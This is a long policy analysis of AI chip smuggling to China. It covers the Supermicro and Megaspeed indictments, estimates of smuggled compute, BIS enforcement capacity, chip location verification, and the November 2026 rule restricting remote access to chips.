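On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the Supermicro indictment. It adds a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman whose companies include one that develops components for missile and radar systems. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao coordinated shipments of Nvidia chips to China and used his companies to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed and for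 customers in China. AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) calls this the administration's most definitive allegation yet about Megaspeed.

The new indictment also describes how a blacklisted buyer can keep buying. Supermicro stopped doing business with Megaspeed in late February 2025, and Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the compliance checks. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be over 8,000 chips. An order from Japan, a close US ally, would have attracted less attention than one from Singapore. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list in June 2025, but prosecutors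 say Liaw was urging Shao to order another 256 servers the next month.

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Supermicro. Megaspeed said in November that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with US export controls (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026). It has also said it is conducting an internal inquiry. Supermicro blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its controls. Sun pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives.

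Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers a week before the indictment that the company had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. He also testified that leaks probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). This is plausible, since Nvidia often sells to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company or reseller. But it fits Megaspeed less well, because Megaspeed reportedly bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia. The government was also slow to act. US authorities say they began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, before the alleged orders through intermediaries in 2025.

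### Estimating the total from known cases

Criminal cases cover only detected smuggling. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated total smuggling through the end of 2025, including undetected shipments, at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips located abroad that Chinese customers rent, a practice US rules generally permitted at the time.

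Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the scale of smuggling twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale, and checked whether the two estimates roughly agreed.

The researchers listed diversion cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. These cases involved about 157,000 chips that were allegedly diverted or missing, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total. Aperia was the next largest, with about 10,000 H100e, and most of the rest were far smaller.

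The researchers then reduced the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some diverted chips may never have reached China. For instance, they assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers got there, and that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. They then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. Their median assumption is that indictments and news reports covered 25% of the smuggled chips, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, though a note to the study gives the top of the range as 60%.

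The total is the number of known chips divided by the detection rate, so when the assumed rate is low, a small change in it changes the total a lot. The first column below assumes every allegation is true. The second starts from about 130,000 H100e, roughly the number that would be known if 25% of Epoch AI's median diversion estimate of 530,000 were detected.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total if all 282,000 alleged H100e reached China | Total if about 130,000 did |
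|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 160,000 |
| 50% | 560,000 | 260,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 530,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |

Lowering the assumed detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimated total by eight, and the case files contain no evidence of which rate is right. Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The analogy is reasonable because catching one chip smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments, which is less true of drug smuggling. But tax authorities can audit people at random to find out how much evasion they normally miss. There is no public equivalent for AI chips, so the detection rate, the most important number in the calculation, is an educated guess.

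### Estimating it from the Chinese market

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, so it doesn't depend on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when reporters published less about the market, and that a vendor usually sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025, when the United States banned sales of Nvidia's H20, it allowed for larger sellers because the Financial Times had reported over $1 billion of smuggled chips in those months, about $400 million of it through a single firm. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82% of chips pass through vendors, and added the rest to its estimate.

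This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The estimate is as uncertain as the diversion estimate, but for a different reason, mainly uncertainty about how much the typical vendor sells. The two medians are fairly close, which is mildly reassuring. The resale figures also make the most extreme entry in the table above, 2.8 million, look unlikely.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging simulated results from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. As a result, the final range starts at 290,000, higher than the bottom of either original range. Averaging two rough estimates reduces error if their errors have different causes. That is only partly true here, because both estimates rely on the same small group of reporters and both need an assumption about which chips smugglers prefer, so the lower bound is probably less reliable than it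 appears.

### Two other estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made an earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covering 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. The ranges below are 90% intervals.

| Period and unit | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
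| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years, H100e | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's estimate for the two years is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 47% higher in computing power. The gap in computing power is larger mostly because the estimates assume different mixes of smuggled chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed fewer of the older A100s than CNAS did, and for 2025 it assumed that about half the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. The indictment gives some support to the Blackwell assumption, since it mentions Blackwell B200s alongside H100s and H200s.

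The three estimates are similar, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS, including the range for sales per vendor. If the vendors reporters met in 2024 were unusually large or exaggerated their sales, all three estimates are too high.

### Do the two largest cases overlap?

Epoch AI treated Company-1 and Megaspeed as separate because they appeared to be different companies and reports suggested that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres. Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice, however, because the December indictment alleges that some of the people who diverted Supermicro servers did so for Megaspeed and its customers.

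The companies still seem to be distinct, especially if Bloomberg is right about OBON. The two figures also measure different things. The Supermicro figure covers servers that Company-1 bought, while the Megaspeed figure is the difference between what Megaspeed itself imported and what Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. A server that went straight from Company-1 to China would be only in the first figure. Double counting would occur only if Megaspeed had imported some of Company-1's servers before they disappeared. In the worst case, if every missing Megaspeed chip were also in the Supermicro figure, the total for the alleged cases would fall from 282,000 H100e to about 171,000, but the true overlap is probably much smaller.

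The indictment could just as easily raise the estimate. If the order for more than 1,000 servers through Japan went ahead and was not part of Company-1's purchases, it should be counted as a new case. The charges also make it more plausible that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, a possibility that Epoch AI had discounted heavily because the evidence came only from journalists. But one investigation has now connected the two largest known schemes. If big smugglers tend to share brokers and financiers, investigators who find one are more likely to find the others, which would suggest a higher detection rate and a lower total.

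### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs data provide evidence that doesn't depend on prosecutors or journalists. Juniewicz found that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion. Smuggling would explain the gap well. Bringing in the servers doesn't break Chinese law, so the importer has little reason to lie to Chinese customs, but the exporter has a strong reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials.

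Two countries' figures for their trade with each other often differ for innocent reasons. The importer may record where goods were made, while the exporter records where they went next. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips.

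If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the average that Epoch AI's figures imply for the Supermicro case. Smuggled chips often sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and if importers declared those higher prices, the number would be between 50,000 and 70,000. This one route could therefore account for 11% to 22% of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate, and the rest could have gone through other countries.

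If Company-1 was in Bangkok and shipped from there, the Supermicro case would explain little of the Malaysian gap. But Megaspeed's data centers are in Malaysia. Its 50,000 missing chips were worth about $1.7 billion, which would explain about half of the gap if they all went directly from Malaysia to China. The rest would have to come from ordinary differences in record-keeping or from smugglers not yet identified.

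## Can enforcement keep track of chips once they are sold?

BIS learns about smuggling from trade and licensing records, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks. None of these routinely shows where a chip is. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says the goal is to find and disrupt large smuggling rings, because preventing all smuggling would be impossible. BIS has few people to do even that.

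### Twenty-five officials abroad

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* reports a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026 and a request for $450 million for 2027. About half of the 2026 money goes to enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the enforcement unit had $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials stationed abroad. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about 20 times the unit's annual budget.

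BIS's overseas staff has grown. It had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* found a single officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which most known smuggling passes. Kessler wants 65 officials abroad.

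In the early 2020s BIS made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, on everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. If each of the 25 officials made one check a week, they would make about 1,250 a year. Epoch AI's estimates imply that more than 3 million AI chips are outside both the United States and China, or about 450,000 servers with eight chips each. If all 1,250 checks were on AI servers and each covered ten, BIS would inspect less than 3% of these servers in a year.

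It therefore matters which sites inspectors choose. Specialists in the United States search shipping records, licenses and intelligence for risky shipments, and an officer abroad then visits the buyer. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce its controls for China and Hong Kong. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations, according to Parker Poe's *When oversight findings lead to more oversight* (2026). A second audit, *Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026), found weaknesses in how BIS picked shipments to check, recorded the results and pursued violators. It covers 2022 and 2023, before most of the known chip smuggling, but BIS uses the same procedure for chips.

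More inspectors would cost little compared with the hardware they inspect. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports a request for nearly $152 million to add 290 agents and 23 support specialists, or about $485,000 per person. At that rate, an officer who made 50 visits a year would cost about $10,000 per visit, while a single eight-chip server costs over $200,000.

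Officials also argue that enforcement pays for itself. In fiscal 2025 the unit had $87 million and brought in $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. But the large settlements Kessler cites came from Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch. These established companies have American assets to protect, whereas a shell company in a third country can close to avoid paying.

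### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification would let BIS check far more chips than its officers can visit. The most promising method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. A reply has to cover the distance twice, so the chip can be no farther away than this:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2 ≈ 150 km per millisecond

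Suppose an owner says their chip is in Singapore. A trusted computer there, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The landmark times the reply, and a central server checks the signature against the chip designer's records. Because the number is random, the owner can't prepare an answer in advance. Another computer in Singapore can't answer for the chip without its secret key.

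Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal from a landmark in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen and back would travel 5,200 km, which takes at least about 17 milliseconds at the speed of light. Light travels about a third slower in glass fiber, which raises the practical minimum to 26 milliseconds, and cables rarely run straight, which adds more time. If the reply arrives in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 450 km of the landmark and cannot be anywhere in China.

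The chip could still be in Kuala Lumpur or on Sumatra. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen but not one data center from another in the same city. The method also works less well near a Chinese border, where reply times from a lawful location and a forbidden one can differ by just a few milliseconds.

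A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip may be in China, or it may be in Singapore behind a congested network. An owner can make a nearby chip look distant by adding delay, but can't remove delay to make a distant chip look nearby. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore describes the method as harder to fool than GPS, though less precise.

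The most common difficulty is a chip that doesn't respond. It may be in a crate, under repair, on a network closed for security reasons, or in China with its connection cut. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that timing reveals little while chips are in transit or in warehouses. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case could not have signed anything, but neither could genuine servers still in their boxes. A rule would need to set how long a chip may go without responding before someone has to physically present it.

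Even then, the system would show when a chip stopped reporting and who was last responsible for it, but usually not where a smuggled chip had gone. This would still be valuable, because BIS learned of the two largest known smuggling schemes only after billions of dollars' worth of hardware had been sold. If 5,000 chips sold to one buyer never came online, an officer would have a reason to visit within weeks.

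CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares timing with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and other ways of locating chips. It judges each method on accuracy, security, and whether regulators could verify the result and repeat the process. Only timing and physical inspection passed. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing.

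That result is good evidence that routine visits are a poor way to monitor millions of chips. But it doesn't show that timing can replace visits, since an alert is of little use unless someone follows it up. If only 1% of 3 million chips stopped responding, BIS would have 30,000 to account for. Many would belong to the same few owners, which would reduce the work, but 25 officials would still need help from exporters or outside auditors.

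### Registries, random checks and rewards

A timing system also needs a record of where each chip is supposed to be. A chip registry would list every serial number with its owner and intended location, and owners would update it after each sale or move. No such registry exists for AI chips. CNAS proposed a simpler version in which sellers would notify BIS of each export, reexport and change of ownership, and argued that BIS could require this under its existing powers. Smugglers could file false notices, but someone would have to sign each one, so investigators could trace a chip found in China to a named seller.

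The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has moved partway toward tracking chips after they are sold. Its November 2026 rule requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centers to investigate whether their customers have owners in China or the other D:5 countries, and the exclusion for American companies in the five high-risk countries comes with reporting requirements. These duties produce records about customers but not a continuous record of each chip.

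A registry makes random inspection much more powerful, because an inspector can draw serial numbers from it and ask to see those machines running. When Nvidia counted Megaspeed's hardware, about 37% of the chips the company had imported were not there. If an inspector had drawn ten chips at random, the chance of finding all ten in place would have been about 1%. Small thefts are harder to catch. If 5% of the chips are missing, an inspector needs to draw 59 to have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip.

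Avellar suggests that independent auditors accredited by BIS could do much of the work in place of government inspectors, using remote video for routine cases and visiting where something looks wrong. BIS has no accreditation system yet. In the Supermicro case, one defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, so BIS or an accrediting body would have to choose the auditor even if the exporter paid.

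Rewards would encourage people who already know about smuggling to report it. A scheme that moves thousands of servers involves warehouse workers, drivers, accountants and rival brokers, any of whom could come forward. CNAS proposes copying the Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and had paid out over $2.2 billion by 2024. Export fines can reach twice the value of the sale, so a tip about a $50 million shipment could bring a $100 million fine and a reward of $10 million to $30 million. But the government has to collect the fine first, which is difficult if the offender has no assets in the United States. A fund with guaranteed minimum rewards would address this problem, at some cost to the taxpayer.

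US authorities have also used a much simpler tool, secretly putting tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. The devices can provide excellent evidence for a prosecution, but only about shipments officials already suspect.

### Limits built into the chip

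Some researchers want chips to have built-in limits on how they can be used. In one design, a chip would need a new digital license every few months and would slow down or stop without it. In another, a chip would exchange data at full speed only with a fixed set of other chips, so that a buyer could use it in a small cluster but not in one large enough to train a frontier model. Unlike location checks, these limits would make a smuggled chip less useful even if nobody found it.

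Use limits are also much harder to build securely. In 2021, Nvidia tried a simple one that roughly halved the speed at which some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 miners had defeated it more generally. People trying to defeat a limit on AI chips would be richer and would have the hardware in their own buildings.

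| Tool | Status in December 2026 | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| BIS end-use checks | In use | About $10,000 a visit, on the assumptions above |
| Location checks by signal delay | Technically feasible on chips that can sign messages; no government system | "Feasible but non-trivial," according to CSET |
| Chip registry | Proposed | A modest database, plus paperwork for every seller |
| Accredited private auditors | Proposed | Probably close to the cost of a BIS visit, with exporters paying |
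| Whistleblower rewards | Senators introduced a bill in April 2025 | A share of the fines collected |
| Licenses or cluster limits on the chip | Research designs | New hardware for the secure versions, so years of development |

Updating the chips and investigating alerts would probably cost more than a timing system's landmark servers. According to CSET's analysis, the system would need between 39 and 500 servers. Even if each cost $20,000 a year, which is a guess, 500 would cost $10 million a year, a twelfth of the enforcement unit's budget.

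### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms," such as periodic location checks, before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorization. The Business Times reports that the act, like the AI Overwatch Act, is now part of the pending defense bill.

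The chip industry opposed the Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions.

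Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool customers could use to track their chips across data centers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. The tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia is also looking outside the company for a chief compliance officer.

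Nvidia's public position on smuggling also changed. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's large systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). The company had announced its new requirement three days before that hearing, when Congress was about to decide whether to legislate.

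The requirement is a limited step forward. Nvidia has given no start date. Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported by late 2025. A requirement for neoclouds misses front companies that pose as ordinary businesses and servers still held by distributors. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, which gives it a reason to be less thorough, so CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers.

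A law would at least cover Nvidia's competitors and all types of buyer. Neither a law nor Nvidia's tool would do much about chips already in China. Those chips matter less each year, because at the recent growth rate of about 2.6-fold a year, chips less than a year old make up roughly 60% of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Would tracking make chips less secure?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* that tracking would create two new targets for hackers. One is the secure part of the chip that holds the signing key. Designers built this part to protect customers' data, and R Street thinks that giving it a path to the network would defeat its purpose. The other is the set of landmark servers. Attackers could overload them or distort their measurements.

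The first danger depends on the design. Chips with this feature can already prove their identity to a distant server through messages relayed by the host computer. A location check could work the same way, without letting anyone send commands to the chip or read its data. But somebody has to write and distribute the new code, and Nvidia's market share is so large that a serious mistake could affect much of the world's AI computing power at once. Outside experts should be able to inspect the code before it becomes compulsory. The danger to landmark servers is easier to manage, as long as a missed check leads to an inquiry and not an automatic shutdown.

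Designers also have to choose where to put the signing function. Ordinary software is cheapest but easiest to alter. New hardware is the most secure but wouldn't cover chips already sold. CSET prefers firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip itself, which R Street dismisses as merely the least bad choice. Even if that's right, a system meant to produce leads doesn't have to be unbreakable. Someone who extracts the key from one chip can fake the location of that chip. To hide 10,000, a smuggler would have to repeat the work or find a flaw they all share, which is what regulators should worry about most.

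In July 2025, shortly after Washington allowed sales of the H20 again, China's internet regulator made a more political accusation. It summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking, but published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that building them in would help hackers. China also had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

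Still, the suspicion has some basis. A chip that reports its location to an American company gives that company information the chip's owner may not want to share, and a buyer can't easily confirm that the chip does nothing else. Proposals for licenses that expire would deliberately build a kill switch into the chip. A government that wants foreigners to accept location checks would do well to let buyers test the code and to rule out remote shutdown in the same law, even though remote shutdown is the more powerful tool.

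Buyers in third countries may be more willing to report where their chips are than the dispute with China suggests. A Malaysian or Brazilian data center already needs a US license for advanced chips. If regular location reports made that license quicker to get, many companies would probably accept them, though buyers who could turn to another supplier would have less reason to agree. In 2025, CNAS proposed that BIS make such reports a condition of importing chips.

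Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's replies to a location check would have the same timing in both cases.

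## Can a state stop foreigners from renting chips they may not buy?

From November 2023, a Chinese company needed a US license to buy advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but it could rent the same chips without one. The first rule restricting these rentals, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect in November 2026. The rule controls the chips that go into data centers, not the rental contract, so its success depends on what the companies that sell and operate the chips know about their customers.

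### Why renting was not an export

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology, but when a company in Shanghai rents chips in Osaka over the internet, the chips stay in Osaka. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that its regulations do not cover computing capacity supplied this way, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes these opinions and explains that BIS has treated software similarly. No export occurs when a foreigner uses a program on an American server, as long as they can't download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology.

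The two opinions predate the first AI chip controls by 13 and 8 years. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, points out that BIS could have narrowed the gap sooner by attaching conditions to chip exports. The government may have held back deliberately, Tan suggests, because open access gave it some view of what Chinese companies were doing, earned money for American firms, and left it a restriction it could threaten to impose later. BIS had much less power over chips inside the United States, because selling chips to a company that operates there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

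### What Chinese companies rented

In December 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a cloud company in Japan $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200s, which have about the same total processing performance (TPP) as 34,000 H100s. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of the same Blackwell generation in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Malaysia's data centers became a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation discussed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Tan stresses that these arrangements were legal. Many of the region's Chinese customers signed contracts for five to seven years.

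Estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies rent range from about 670,000 to one million H100-equivalents (H100e). No public register lists the rentals, but subtracting the computing power located in China from the total available to China gives a similar result. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.7 million H100e. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria reached this figure by adding up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and estimated access to Western clouds. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 2 million H100e were physically in China at the end of 2025, which leaves about 700,000 for rentals. Replacing Epoch AI's smuggling estimate with ChinaTalk's lower one raises the remainder to about 900,000.

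ChinaTalk checked the 2.7 million total by estimating how much computing power China's AI industry needs. It calculated that about 558,000 H100e could run the country's chatbots, business services, recommendation systems and other AI, and train new models. It then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, which gave a total of 2.8 million. The two totals are close, but the second depends heavily on the assumed 20%. If 30% of the chips were working, the total would be 1.9 million, leaving nothing for rentals, and if 10% were, it would be 5.6 million.

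If the range of 670,000 to one million is roughly right, Chinese companies gained at least as much computing power by renting legally as they did from smuggled chips, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling. The Tencent and INF Tech deals together account for only 4% to 6% of the rented computing power.

### What the November rule requires

The rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The same announcement says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was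 not written by BIS."

A company now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to D:5 companies, meaning those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, and Tencent's order was 45 times that size.

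BIS reviews these applications case by case, but it would presume denial if a Chinese company sought to buy H200s for its own data center in Japan. The company therefore has a better chance of renting the chips there than of buying them.

The rule still requires a license for a shipment or transfer of chips, not for remote access itself, so the 2009 opinion survives in a narrower form. Some summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), wrongly say that the rule treats remote access as an export. But under US export law, a transfer can include a change in how somebody uses an item inside a foreign country, even if the item never moves. A Japanese data center that bought its chips for local customers therefore needs a license before it starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current owner had no part in the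 original sale. The requirement also covers American chips built into a foreign-made server, because the rule has no minimum share of American content.

Data centers that were already serving D:5 companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that otherwise they "face future export restrictions." This threat is serious for a cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for one that is content to keep earning what it can from the servers it has.

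Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt. ChinaTalk estimates that China's recommender systems need about 30,000 H100e running continuously, roughly an eighth of what the country needs to run finished AI systems. The same chips could train a language model, and the provider would have to examine the customer's work to know which they were being used for. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so.

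The rule also includes claims about whether earlier rentals were legal, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable." Companies had good reason to think that such deals were lawful. According to Wiley, export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access before this rule, and Tan described the rentals as "perfectly legal" as late as May 2026. However, the 2009 and 2014 opinions were about the service and did not excuse a seller who shipped chips knowing they would support a forbidden military use. They might also offer little protection if the supposed tenant had really bought the servers through a front company. Operators that relied on the opinions for ordinary rentals seem to have the better argument.

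### Who has to know what?

The rule requires a server maker to consider who will use its machines, and a data center operator to identify its customers and their owners. As elsewhere in export law, a company that is aware something is highly probable is treated as knowing it.

The company that supplies the chips may be several contracts removed from the one that uses them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Malaysian data center owned by YTL. In such an arrangement, the server maker may deal with only one of the three companies. The rule covers indirect access, so adding companies to the chain doesn't remove the license requirement, but it does make it easier for each of them to claim ignorance.

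It is easy to establish who owns a public company like Tencent, but it can be very hard for a shell company in Singapore. Tan warns that anonymous shell companies can hide the real owner and virtual private networks can hide where users connect from. The duty to investigate covers any direct or indirect ownership or control from a D:5 country, while the license requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese minority stake is therefore a reason to investigate further but may not by itself require a license.

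Large leases are harder to hide than small ones. A billion-dollar lease takes long negotiations, a lot of electricity and usually bank loans, and the bank will want to know who will pay the rent. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that banks have put loans for data centers with Chinese tenants on hold and that some operators are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Someone who wants a few hundred chips for three months will attract much less attention.

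### Can customers split their orders?

A customer could try to stay below 12 million TPP at each of many data centers. The rule deals with the simplest version of this by adding together "linked data centers," sites connected so that they pool computing power, divide the work and keep copies of the same data. A provider can't escape the rule by putting 300 B200s in each of ten buildings and connecting them.

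A customer who rents from ten unrelated providers is harder to catch. Each provider knows only about its own share, so perhaps none has the knowledge that triggers the license requirement. Splitting the rental helps the customer less if the chips are for training, because chips exchange updates constantly during training, and spreading one run over distant sites slows it down. Tencent would need at least 45 sites to replace its 15,000 B200s without exceeding the threshold at any of them.

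Running a finished model is much easier to split among providers than training one, because each copy works independently. About 330 B200s could hold roughly 40 copies of a model with a trillion weights, and a Chinese company could rent that many chips from each of dozens of providers. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may do more training at home and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

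Even one data center just below the threshold could train a model that was impressive two years ago. The developer of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, reported using 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, whose arithmetic performance is about the same as an H100's. A group of 760 such chips could do that in five months. According to ChinaTalk, the true figure was probably 50% higher, which would make it seven and a half months. That is too slow for a company trying to keep up with the frontier, and current models take far more computing power.

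INF Tech could have repeated DeepSeek's reported training run in about three weeks with its 2,300 Blackwell chips. Tan thinks the chips were enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This is fair for the largest American models, but it understates what a company can do with a medium-sized rental.

The rule's wording may create another way to split an order. BIS's explanation refers to computing power supplied to "companies" in one place and to "an entity" in another. If the threshold applies to each customer separately, a single data center could serve dozens of Chinese customers with 700 H100s each without a license, and several of those customers could be fronts for the same laboratory. If it applies to all customers together, two start-ups with 400 H100s each would trigger the license requirement. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment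 on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power, so the final version may be clearer.

### Identity checks and the Remote Access Security Act

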